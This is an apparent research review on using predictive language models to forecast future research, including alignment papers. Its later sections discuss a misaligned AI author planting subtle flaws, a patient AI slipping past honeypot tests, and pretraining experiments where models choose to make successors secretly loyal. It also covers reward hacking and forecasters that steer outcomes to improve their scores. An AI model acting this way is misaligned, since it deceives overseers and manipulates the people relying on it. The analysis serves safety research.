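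The study has unusually thorough controls. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the end of GPT-4.1's training data, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on superficial cues. Its accuracy was nearly the same whether the newer or the older idea won, and it held up when they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. They found a slight bias toward longer descriptions. On 35 ideas with unpublished experimental results, the system's accuracy was 63.6%. The drop from 77% could mean that these ideas were harder to judge or that some leakage remained in the main test, but the set is too small to tell which.

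Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger dataset of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark results. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. A version trained to explain its reasoning before answering reached 71.35%. They kept the training ideas out of the test set, but both sets cover the same years. The model may therefore have read about some of the test results before fine-tuning, so 77.1% isn't strictly a measure of forecasting. To address this, they also tested on 705 pairs from other fields, drawn from papers from 2024 onward, and on the pairs from Wen and colleagues. They report that some of the skill carried over to both.

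A model that can rank ideas could help somebody asking for predicted research by supplying the score for finished texts, which was the weakest part of the training method described in the previous section. Wen and colleagues suggest using their system to reward a model that generates ideas. But their system learned from pairs of ideas with a clear winner on a numerical benchmark. Many alignment proposals are about systems that do not exist yet, and no current benchmark would show which of two such proposals is better.

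### Writing a result that nobody has yet

The best published example from PreScience is a prediction of a paper, posted on September 26, 2025, about questions that a language model cannot answer from the text it has. The researchers had found a direction in the model's internal activations that indicates when a question is unanswerable, and they could change the model's behavior by adding or removing it. Given the paper's authors, six influential papers and the earlier literature, the GPT-5 agent wrote an abstract titled "Answerability Directions" that described nearly the same method. It scored 9 out of 10. GPT-4o, which lacked the agent's search tools, proposed a generic "unified framework" and scored 4.

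GPT-5 deserves some credit, though two of the six influential papers were on related topics. One was about linear structure in how models represent truth, and the other was about finding signs of unanswerability in their hidden states. In its abstract, GPT-5 also reported that simple probes work across datasets and models and that interventions provide causal evidence, but it had run no experiments. The real researchers had, and their findings were similar, so the guess was good. Still, a reader in 2024 would have had a promising idea and a confident description of evidence that did not exist. This matters less for a mathematical proof, since the proof itself is the evidence, but PreScience only covers titles and abstracts.

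Finding the right starting point is also difficult. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) splits discovery into finding an earlier paper that can inspire a new hypothesis and then composing the hypothesis. In one test, a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned only on data from before October 2025, searched 3,035 candidate papers for the one that had inspired a given paper from October 2025. The true inspiration was among its top 25 choices in 20% of 200 cases. Random choice would succeed less than 1% of the time, so the model had learned something about which papers inspire new ones. But counting its top 100 choices raised the success rate only to 29%.

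Models trained entirely on old text, such as talkie, allow a more ambitious test, because the discoveries made after their cutoff are on record. Levine and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, but they leave this for future work. They tested programming instead, which did not exist at talkie's 1930 cutoff. They showed models trained on old text a few short Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem.

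The models solved some of the problems, and performance improved slowly but steadily with model size. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt gave talkie a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood inverse functions. The solution does go beyond the training data, although the prompt supplied the programming language and almost all of the answer.

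These models are also much weaker than modern ones, so they were unlikely to discover relativity, and we can conclude less from their failures. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM, their model with a 1913 cutoff, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions where guessing gives about 25%. It scored 27.9%, while Talkie scored 35.6% and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%.

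Part of the problem is the poor quality of scanned text. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. In April 2026 they estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would make the test much more informative. For now, the only models that might be able to make a major discovery have already read about the historical ones, so they can't be tested on them.

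### How leakage inflates the scores

Suppose a model was trained on the answers to 20% of the questions in a test with two choices per question, and guesses on the rest. It would score about 60% without forecasting anything. The forecasting studies try to prevent this by using only papers published after a model's training cutoff, but Luo and colleagues note that the cutoff a developer reports can differ from the real one. Limiting a model's input to old papers doesn't help if the model was trained on the new ones.

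GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, shows how easily this happens in historical tests. Its standard version "includes some post-1900 data", according to the Hugging Face model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. The developer built models for reasoning about physics on a version that had further training on physics texts from before 1905, according to another card, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. Max Planck introduced the energy quantum in December 1900, and Hendrik Lorentz published the transformations at the core of special relativity in 1904. If such a model proposed that energy comes in discrete amounts, it might be reproducing Planck's idea from its training data. The developer has also trained a separate series of models on pre-1900 text only, which would be the right one for a rediscovery test.

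The question can also leak the answer. *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark for recovering the idea of a published paper, points out that earlier rediscovery tests in chemistry and other fields gave models background and inspirations selected from the target paper. Its test provides the paper's full bibliography and adds no hints about the idea. This gives away less, but the authors still compiled the bibliography after they had the idea.

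Researchers can measure leakage by comparing models that differ only in their cutoff. *SciTBERT* (2026) provides such a series for science, with a separate model for every year from 2013 to 2025. Each one learns from scratch on papers, patents and web pages that existed by the end of its year, and its list of word pieces also comes from text of that period. A researcher could run the same forecasting method on the 2018 and 2025 models and test both on papers from 2019. If the 2025 model does much better, leakage is a likely reason. Because these models only fill in missing words, they can help with ranking and classification but can't write predicted research.

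Leakage doesn't always have a large effect. GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models in PreScience had training data from after the start of the test period, but none of them scored higher than GPT-5. Ajith and colleagues examined the overlap directly and found it made no substantial difference. Li and colleagues propose the safest test, which is to record the forecasts and then wait for the papers to appear.

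### From months to decades

IdeaForecastBench tests forecasts at most four months ahead, and the PreScience test papers all appeared within a year. Many papers published in the next few months are already in progress, and their authors have often published the work that leads up to them. A model can do fairly well on such papers by extending that earlier work. A post from 2050 would build on decades of results unavailable to the model, and it might use concepts that nobody has introduced yet.

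Ajith and colleagues tried something close to the previous section's suggestion of chaining short predictions to reach further ahead. Starting from the literature of October 1, 2024, they simulated 12 months of AI research day by day. Software predicted teams of authors and chose earlier papers for them to build on, GPT-5 wrote the abstracts, and the generated papers joined the literature for the following days. The generated papers were less varied than the real ones from the same period. They also became less novel over the year, mainly because they increasingly resembled earlier generated papers. The predicted teams and references were more varied than the real ones, so the loss of variety probably came from GPT-5's abstracts. A chain that loses variety within a year is unlikely to reach the unexpected ideas of the next 25 years.

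Results might still be easier to predict than the papers that lead to them. Researchers often reach the same theorem or invention by different routes, so a model would not have to guess every intermediate step correctly. This is most plausible in mathematics, where a strong enough model could work out a result from what people already know. The model has to guess how experiments turn out when a result depends on ones nobody has run. Even at the 77% accuracy Wen and colleagues measured for choosing between two ideas, five independent guesses would all be right about 27% of the time.

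## What if the model predicts that an AI wrote the research?

A predictive model has to estimate who wrote a text, because different authors would continue it differently. In the examples so far, the likely authors were people, such as a capable researcher, a confused one or somebody writing a joke. But AI systems also write text, and the more impressive the text a user asks for, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. That AI may be misaligned and writing to manipulate its readers. Hubinger and colleagues consider this one of the method's major challenges.

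They compare research with chess. In 1990, the best explanation for an exceptionally strong game was that exceptional people had played it. By 2022, a computer had almost certainly played it, even if the moves were the same. If AI systems overtake human researchers in the same way, a brilliant paper will also suggest an AI author. The growing amount of AI-written text online adds to the problem by making an AI author more probable for any text, good or bad.

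Given the heading "The future of AI", the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-002 wrote a few bland paragraphs about jobs and misuse and ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." When Hubinger and colleagues asked for the author at the start of the article instead, it gave the name "Sophia". The model may have recognized the finished text as typical AI writing, or it may have learned that only AI-written articles close with such a line. OpenAI had also post-trained this model, which could make it more likely to call itself an AI. When Hubinger and colleagues later tried to reproduce the sample, they got different text even at temperature zero. The sample illustrates the problem, but it is weak evidence for it because there are so many possible explanations.

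### What a misaligned author could do

If a model expects a misaligned AI to be in control by 2050, then when a user asks it for an alignment paper from that year, it may predict one that the AI would write. The paper might present a method with a flaw too subtle for human readers to notice, so that any system people built with it would serve the AI's aims. The method could be dangerous even though the AI exists only in the prediction, because the user could still build a system with it.

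An AI that had already taken over would have no obvious reason to write papers, but *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* suggests that it might do so to gain influence in worlds it does not control. It might expect people in those worlds to predict its world and use the results, and faking a thousand years of alignment research would take it very little effort. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect every misaligned AI to do this, but they argue that a few are enough to create the problem if the predictive model has information about them. This is one of the more speculative steps in the argument. An AI might well ignore readers it can't be sure exist, and a model that assigned this motive a lower probability would also assign a lower probability to forged papers.

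A predictor can be dangerous without being superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a human researcher trying as hard as possible to write what a malicious superintelligence would write. The result would be untrustworthy even though the researcher is only human, and hundreds of such researchers could be a serious threat. A human-level model would get many details wrong and would presumably miss any trick beyond its own ability, so careful readers would have some chance of catching it. A model could imitate a misaligned superintelligence without having trained on anything written by one, as long as it gives some probability to such an AI existing, as many people do.

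Because the model may predict research written by a misaligned AI, asking it for future research looks safe only if the future was already going to be safe. If misaligned AIs are unlikely ever to exist, people will have written most of the predicted research, but humanity will also need it less. If misaligned AIs are likely to exist, they will have written many of the predicted papers. Conditioning the model reduces the overall danger only if users can find conditions that make a misaligned author unlikely even when misaligned AIs are likely to exist.

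### How unlikely a request can be

Let *q* be the model's probability that a misaligned AI exists and can forge any observation the user might ask for. Assume that this AI would produce the requested text with certainty. Let *p* be the probability that humans would produce the text if there were no such AI. By Bayes' rule, once the model has the text as its condition, the probability that the AI is behind it is

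P(AI | text) = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*).

If *q* = 0.001 and humans would produce the text with probability 0.01, the AI's share is about 9%. If humans would produce it with probability 0.00001, the AI's share is about 99%. The AI is equally capable in both cases, but it is the more likely author of the second text because that text is so hard for humans to produce.

The two explanations are about equally probable when *p* equals *q*. Hubinger and colleagues treat *q* as the minimum for *p*, since a user who asks for anything less probable should expect text written by the AI. A user who wants real safety needs *p* to be far above that minimum. If *q* is 0.001, keeping the risk to 1% requires a text that humans had about a 10% chance of producing anyway. Endorsements and other observations don't help if the AI can forge them too.

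Someone with no good alternative might accept more risk. For this case, *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* gives the rule of never conditioning on an event less probable than the odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that the best alternative plan succeeds. If the odds of a manipulative AI are 0.001 and the alternative has a 20% chance of success, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, the limit is 0.00025. At that limit, the odds are 4 to 1 that the AI wrote the text. The user has only a 20% chance of getting human research, so even if human research always worked, the prediction would be no better than the alternative. The post advises staying well above the limit, because going near it would take extraordinary confidence in the estimates.

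This argument relies heavily on the assumption that the AI can forge any observation. In a comment on the post, Jermyn pointed out that the AI might have to guess what the user will ask for. If it guesses correctly with probability *g*, the evidence favors the AI by only *g* to *p* instead of 1 to *p*. He suggested preparing ten conditions and picking one at random, so that *g* would be at most 0.1.

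James Lucassen, who wrote the post with Evan Hubinger, doubted that this would help. Suppose four events would each help the research, only one can happen, and each has a probability of 1/8. If the user picks one at random, the AI guesses it with probability 1/4, so the evidence favors the AI by 2 to 1. But the user would get the same ratio by conditioning on "one of these four events happens", which has a probability of 1/2. Jermyn agreed and concluded that users should choose the least specific condition that works. Lucassen wanted a proof before abandoning the idea, because the result might differ in more complicated cases.

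### How many bits imitation can buy

johnswentworth reached a similar limit by counting bits. Each bit of optimization halves the range of possible outcomes, so it takes five bits to single out one outcome in 32. He imagines a future model, GPT-12, that gives humanity a 1-in-32 chance of surviving the arrival of powerful AI. Humanity then needs five bits, and a request for research from a future without an AI takeover has to supply them.

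If the chance is closer to one in a million, the request needs 20 bits, and most futures that satisfy it are strange. Perhaps an asteroid or a nuclear war killed everyone before AI could take over, or aliens intervened. Almost none of these futures contain researchers working undisturbed for decades. johnswentworth concludes that imitating humans can provide only a limited number of bits, and that it can save humanity only if humanity is already reasonably close to safety.

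Jermyn replied that a world can be unlikely without requiring much optimization. A user could specify rain on August 14, sun on August 15, and so on for weeks. Any such sequence is extremely improbable, but weather is so unpredictable that an ordinary world could easily have produced it. The user could also choose weather that would change turnout in key districts and elect politicians who regulate AI tightly. Jermyn conceded that the model might instead predict that an AI was controlling the weather. The condition helps only if the probability of a misaligned AI falls faster than the probability of the world as a whole.

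Another comment in the discussion describes someone walking into a room and finding ten coins laid out, all heads. By chance this would happen one time in 1,024, but the obvious explanation is that a person arranged them.

Lucassen's reasoning helps to settle how strongly the weather condition points to an AI. If the user picks an arbitrary sequence with a probability of one in a million, an AI that doesn't know the choice is no more likely to match it than chance is, so the sequence is no evidence of an AI. But the user wants a sequence that swings an election. If 1,000 of a million equally likely sequences would do that, the condition favors an AI by 1,000 to 1, whichever of them the user picks. That is about 10 bits of evidence for an AI, instead of the 20 implied by the improbability of the exact sequence. Jermyn was therefore right that this improbability overstates the evidence, but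 the improbability of getting any election-swinging sequence still counts.

### Near dates and slower AI progress

In *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022), a follow-up to his first post, Jermyn describes two ways a user can lead the model to predict research written by a deceptive AI. The user can ask about a distant future, when there has been more time for such an AI to appear, or about a near future so unlikely that a deceptive AI is the best explanation for it.

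He therefore proposes asking for only five years of work from the Alignment Forum, or fewer if five seems too risky. The user can steer this research mildly, for instance by conditioning on researchers spending more time on the most important parts of the problem. The user can then ask what the researchers wish they had done instead. This could reveal the weaknesses of several research programs before anyone has spent years on them.

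Near dates work much less well for a request as ambitious as a full solution to alignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans have a 0.01% chance of finding one within a year and a 5% chance within ten years, and that the chance that a misaligned AI capable of faking one exists is 0.1% after one year and 5% after ten. A predicted solution would then have about a 91% chance of coming from the AI for the one-year request and about a 51% chance for the ten-year request. The later date carries less risk in this example, but both requests are still unsafe.

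Another remedy is to condition on events that slow AI progress. Hubinger and colleagues mention disasters at chip factories, broken supply chains, a large rise in the price of computing and a severe solar flare. Jermyn gives a milder example, a US ban on exporting chip designs. American companies design most of the chips used for AI, but factories abroad make them, so a ban might delay AI development by a few years while new factories were built in the United States. Such a protectionist law would not be very surprising.

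These conditions can lower the probability that somebody builds a misaligned AI during the predicted period, but not the probability that one already exists. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.1% to an existing misaligned AI and 5% to a new one within the period. Conditioning on an export ban that has a probability of 20% might cut the risk from a new AI to 1%. It also raises the risk from an existing AI to about 0.5%, because that AI could have faked the ban. The total risk still falls from about 5% to about 1.5%. But if the user conditions on a nuclear war that has a probability of 0.05% and makes new AIs impossible, the risk from an existing AI, which could also fake the war, rises to about two-thirds. Conditioning on the war is therefore far more dangerous than conditioning on the ban.

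These probabilities are the model's own, and users may not know them. A model that is better than its users at predicting international politics might assign a much lower probability to nuclear war than they do. Hubinger and colleagues suggest first asking the model for its probabilities of future events, but they expect this to be substantially harder for a counterfactual present.

Jermyn also considers larger changes, such as the rise of a religion that finds dignity only in the products of human work and turns society away from AI. The user has to make AI very unlikely in the period, for instance with the chip ban, before adding these stranger changes, perhaps a month at a time. If the stranger changes came first, the most probable explanation for such a sudden shift in human values might be an AI manipulating people.

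### A textbook from the year 4000

Jermyn's textbook prompt, from *Conditioning Generative Models*, describes an extreme case of slowed AI progress, a world that bans machine learning research for two thousand years. Under the ban, chips with more than 10,000 transistors are controlled substances. Programs that perform optimization get the same kind of scrutiny as aircraft software, and chips run only officially signed software. Some people break the ban, but none builds a system with human-level abilities in any area.

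Each detail is meant to exclude an AI author. Jermyn worried that even two thousand years might be too short, and that the most probable world fitting the prompt might then contain confused researchers or a secretly built AI. He proposed generating several versions of the textbook from slightly different histories and checking them against each other. This would expose random errors, but if a capable AI wrote every version, it could make the same false claim in each.

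One commenter objected that the history is so improbable that a deceptive AI might be the most likely explanation for it. Such an AI could have taken over and staged the ban and the research so that people elsewhere would predict its world and copy it into their own. Jermyn asked why this would be more probable than people doing something strange, given how much the model has learned about people. The commenter preferred to assume the worst and predict only worlds that are fairly probable given the present. The formula above supports the commenter's view, at least if an AI could stage the history. Two thousand years of successful worldwide restraint would have to be more probable than *q*, and few people would give such restraint a one in a thousand chance.

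The prompt also contradicts the training data, which describes the machine learning research and powerful chips developed after 2000. In the follow-up, Jermyn dropped the assumption that a model can predict such an altered past. A model asked about a world without an industrial revolution might still predict airplanes, because they appear so often in its data. He therefore allowed only conditions on events after the training data ends, which rules out the textbook prompt as he first wrote it.

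### Testing the author, or choosing a better one

If users can't exclude an AI author, they might still find out whether it is misaligned. Jermyn proposed doing this with "honeypots", prompts that describe an opportunity only a misaligned AI would take. In one, a country's leaders promise its weapons and factories to any superhuman AI that helps destroy a rival country. The predicted researcher, Alice, then answers questions as before. The user also has the model predict what people in that world observe. If an AI has taken over, Alice was probably a misaligned AI.

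An earlier version had all of humanity surrender unconditionally, but Jermyn worried that this was implausible enough to make Alice suspicious. He acknowledged the deeper problem that an AI could avoid every obvious trap and steer events only very gradually, perhaps over a million years. A honeypot can therefore expose a misaligned AI that acts crudely, but an AI that passes the test could still be misaligned and patient.

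The user could also accept an AI author and try to make it an aligned one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning the model on all the major AI companies having adopted a safer way to build AI. This requires the user to know of a safer way, and it isn't clear why people wouldn't use it to build an AI directly instead of predicting what one would write. Hubinger and colleagues answer that a prompt can describe more cooperation, testing and transparency than the real world is likely to have.

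It could also include news reports that a technique works, without a detailed explanation of the technique. If the model assigns the technique some chance of working, the reports raise that chance. If the model assigns it no chance, the reports instead raise the probability that somebody was mistaken or lying. Hubinger and colleagues see the approach mainly as a fallback in case an attempt to exclude AI authors fails.

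### Changing the training data

Developers could instead train a model only on text from before AI systems were common and have it predict no further than the present. The relevant *q* is then the probability that a misaligned AI existed at the earlier date, which should be much lower. However, the models trained on old text described in the previous section had far less data to learn from and were much weaker. A later cutoff would lose less data but offer less protection. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* adds that people could use hindsight by conditioning such a model on a research plan that nobody tried at the time but that later proved promising.

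If developers keep the recent data and only ask about the past, the model will have data showing that the events in the prompt did not happen. If the prompt describes a nuclear war in 2020, the model may treat it as fiction or as evidence that somebody has manipulated the record.

Removing all AI-written text from the data would preserve more of the recent human writing. The hope is that the model learns that its data never includes AI output, even though it knows that AIs exist. For this to work, the filter has to be nearly perfect, because even a few AI-written documents would teach the model that such text can get through. Developers also can't control how a model generalizes from the filter. Hubinger and colleagues' most serious objection is that a misaligned AI could persuade people to write what it wants, so even text written by humans could serve the AI.

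### Does text about misaligned AI make models misaligned?

Recent experiments have tested the related question of whether training text about AI affects how a model behaves when a prompt identifies it as an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, including negative portrayals of fictional machines like HAL 9000. For the other two, they added synthetic documents about AIs in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

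They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not those in the other 1,503.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
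|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The clearest result is the drop from 45% to 9%, which also carried over to scenarios the documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because adding them raised the rate by only six points, and not at all in the other scenarios. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. Tice and colleagues also lacked the resources to repeat each training run with different random starting points, which would have shown how much the rates vary between runs.

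Post-training reduced the differences but didn't remove them. When a system prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained with bad examples chose it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on bad behavior early may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. But when they added the bad examples only late in training, some of the increase in misaligned choices remained after post-training.

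Other experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area starts behaving badly in others. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned responses in an artificial pre-training dataset from 32.5% to 100%, then trained the models to behave badly in one narrow area. As the share grew, the rate of misaligned responses in other areas rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment.

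*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task. Standard post-training made their model behave safely in chat-like conversations, but not when it carried out tasks as an agent. The misalignment beyond reward hacking disappeared when they added documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behavior. *Alignment midtraining for animals* also reports Hubinger's warning that the problem could become far worse once models start to classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because the text about such AIs is much more negative.

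These results support one part of the argument about AI authors, that a model's prediction of what an AI would do depends partly on how its training text portrays AIs. This also matters for ordinary chat assistants, since their prompts usually say that an AI is answering. Hubinger and colleagues advise against asking a predictive model to predict an AI at all. But the models in these experiments were told that they were AIs, and none of the experiments tested whether a model asked for exceptionally good human research switches to predicting an AI author. The models also chose between two described actions, which is far easier than writing a paper with a hidden flaw.

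The experiments also suggest a remedy, which is to add examples of well-behaved AIs to the training data. This helped more than removing text about AI, and it lowered scores on tests of general ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points. But Tice and colleagues added about 15 million synthetic documents across both kinds, all written by other AI models. Doing the same for a predictor conflicts with keeping AI-written text out of its training data. An accurate predictor might also treat invented stories about well-behaved AIs as poor evidence of how a real superhuman AI would behave.

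### Dividing the work

A user could first ask the model how to condition it safely. Humans are more likely to make progress on this smaller question than to solve alignment completely, so the predicted research is more likely to have a human author. The user still needs a reason to trust that answer, and the predicted researchers might conclude that no safe method exists. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a cautious developer could waste its lead over competitors by finding this out too late, and they recommend that people work on the question themselves in the meantime.

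Dividing a large problem among many short predictions also keeps each request modest, but the risks add up. If each run independently has a 0.001 chance of returning a misaligned AI's text, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs returns such text is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

However, the runs may not be independent. Suppose the model can predict with certainty whether misaligned AIs are coming, and only its users are unsure. Then either all the texts come from humans or all come from an AI, and a thousand runs are no riskier than one. If the model's prediction is uncertain, the risk grows with the number of runs. Taking a majority vote among several answers to each question would help, provided that a single malicious answer can't do serious damage before the vote.

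Parallel runs are of little use for research in which each step depends on the one before. An alternative is to take five years of predicted research, condition the model on that research existing today, and ask for five more. Jermyn rejects this because five years of research appearing overnight would almost certainly mean that a powerful AI was involved. Hubinger and colleagues note that the model might eventually infer, correctly, that a predictive model produced the research, but it could still expect that predictive model to be misaligned.

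A reader of johnswentworth's post suggested a variant in which the predicted researcher repeatedly wakes up on the same day, with notes on all previous work but no memory of it. Each prediction then covers only a short period, which leaves little time for an AI to take over. But the notes would still need an explanation, and the model could predict that an AI wrote them, because so much brilliant work would be unusual on an ordinary day.

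### Asking for less

Even with these remedies, the method can produce at most what a group of humans could plausibly have written. Hubinger and colleagues accept this limit and recommend asking for no more than the model can do. If the model can't solve the alignment problem, asking it for a full solution makes it more likely to predict an AI author and doesn't improve the answer.

To find the right level, they suggest preparing a list of less and less probable conditions, measuring how the results improve along the list, and stopping when they no longer do. This is practical when people can check the answers. It is much harder for alignment research, because people may not be able to tell whether a paper has improved or has only become more persuasive, and a manipulative author would aim to be persuasive. As a model becomes more capable, the stopping point also moves toward texts that humans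 are less likely to write, so the method is most dangerous with the most capable models. A user who stops in time also can't prevent someone else with a similar model from asking for more.

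## What if the prediction changes the outcome?

When people read a prediction about future research and act on it, they can change what research gets done. If a model forecasts that next year's best alignment papers will be about a certain technique, a funder may offer grants for it and students may choose it for their theses. Next year's papers may then be about that technique partly because of the forecast, which would make the prediction self-fulfilling. A forecast can also defeat itself, for example if a model predicts that two groups will soon publish the same result and one of them drops the project in response. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, asks how likely this is for the predictions of an influential market forecaster.

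The main worry is that a predictor scored on accuracy can raise its score by making the world easier to predict, as well as by improving its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that highly predictable worlds are not generally good, since dead people are easier to predict than living people.

A fixed point is a prediction that is still accurate after people have reacted to it. There can be several. If investors trust a model's stock forecasts, a predicted rise makes them buy and a predicted fall makes them sell, so either forecast may come true. People would presumably refuse to carry out a plan if the model predicted a catastrophe, which rules out some bad fixed points. But a bad future can still look good to people reading the forecast, and a predicted crash can come true even if nobody wants it, because each investor who expects it is better off selling.

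### When the best-scoring forecast is false

Suppose a model reports a probability *p* that a research program will succeed within five years. A higher number attracts more researchers, so the true probability of success becomes 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The reported probability matches the true one only when *p* is 0.5, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Now score the report by its squared error, also known as the Brier score. The loss is (1 − *p*)² if the program succeeds and *p*² if it fails, so lower is better. The expected loss is

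(0.1 + 0.8*p*) × (1 − *p*)² + (0.9 − 0.8*p*) × *p*² = 0.1 + 0.6*p* − 0.6*p*².

| Reported probability | True probability after the report | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The only accurate report, 0.5, has the worst expected score. The expected loss is the squared error in the probability plus the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect forecaster. At 0.5 the error is zero, but the remaining uncertainty is 0.25. At 1 the error adds only 0.01, and the uncertainty falls to 0.09. Reports of 0 and 1 score equally well, so the scoring does not favor success. A report of 0 would lead people to abandon a program that could have had an even chance of success.

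Language models train on a different score, the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The penalty is infinite if a report of 0 or 1 turns out wrong, so this score discourages complete certainty. Under this score, the best reports in the example are about 0.96 and 0.04, but the true probabilities are about 0.87 and 0.13.

### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

Both scores are "strictly proper", which means that a forecaster who can't affect the outcome does best by reporting exactly what it believes. This guarantee fails once predictions affect outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with a single fixed point in which another report scores better. If the effect of predictions varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring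 report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

Treutlein and Hudson explain the result in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* by comparing the forecaster to a trader. A trader who already owns many contracts that pay out if a candidate wins may overpay for a few more when the higher price itself improves the candidate's chances. The gain on the old contracts outweighs the small loss on the new ones.

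Oesterheld and colleagues also give an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money, and the formula for their response has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% are equally good, and both are better than 60%. But a forecast of 100% scores best, even though the true probability of a run is then 94.6%.

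For questions with only two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can make the report with the best expected score as close to accurate as the rule's designer likes, provided there is a known limit on how much predictions influence the outcome. However, such a rule rewards accuracy heavily at some probabilities and hardly at all at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. This second case is the one that matters for predicting research, because a paper has a vast number of possible texts.

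The errors can be substantial. In 948 simulated worlds with five outcomes each, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the truth, which is about the same as putting one outcome seven percentage points too high and another seven too low. The worlds were random linear formulas, so errors in real forecasts could be larger or smaller.

### What training on past data leaves open

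These results assume a predictor that knows how people will respond and chooses the report with the best expected score. Ordinary training may not produce such a predictor. A language model learns from text written before it existed, so its predictions never changed that text. A model that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it can make identical predictions throughout training and get identical scores. Training therefore favors neither, and the difference would appear only once people acted on the outputs. But the training text includes people reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts, so a model could learn to do the same.

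Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein give a reason for optimism in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Both kinds of model have to estimate probabilities, but the one that maximizes its score also has to calculate what to report, which gives it no advantage in training. Training may therefore be more likely to produce the simpler model. A commenter on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* similarly objected that real predictors are models fitted to past observations and then extrapolated, not agents locked in a box and told to be accurate. The reply was that the best-fitting model might itself be goal-directed, because goal-directed systems are more general.

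Later training can remove the ambiguity, for better or worse. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* compares two ways of updating a model on live forecasts. One moves the forecast toward each outcome, treating the outcome as if the forecast had not affected it. In the example above, repeatedly replacing the forecast with the true probability it led to takes it from 0.9 to 0.82, then 0.756, and eventually to 0.5. The other, reinforcement learning, favors forecasts that score well, including those that do so by influencing the outcome. It would push the forecast toward 0 or 1 from any starting point other than 0.5.

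Selection between models can have the same effect as reinforcement learning. If developers try many training setups and keep the model whose live forecasts score best, they may select one that influences outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives economic competition as another possible cause, since customers may also prefer the forecaster with the best record.

Predictions change outcomes in practice. Crime forecasts affect where police go, and inflation forecasts affect what people buy. The evidence that an AI would learn to exploit this comes from proofs and toy simulations. Hudson trained small networks that learned to steer a simulated decision maker, but the training deliberately rewarded them for their effect on the decision. None of these studies tested a deployed language model or a forecast of research.

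### A future full of predictions

A model asked for research from 2050 has to predict a world where people read the output of predictive models, probably including its own successors. A commenter on johnswentworth's post argued that GPT-12 would have shaped most of the future it was predicting, and added, "If GPT-n doubles the chance of success, the only fixed point is success."

The remark is almost correct if doubling stops at certainty. A 1-in-32 chance reaches 100% after five doublings and stays there. But zero is also a fixed point, because doubling zero leaves zero. It could plausibly represent a self-fulfilling prediction of failure. A model that predicts the field will fail may output the useless papers of a failing field, and people who rely on those papers may then fail.

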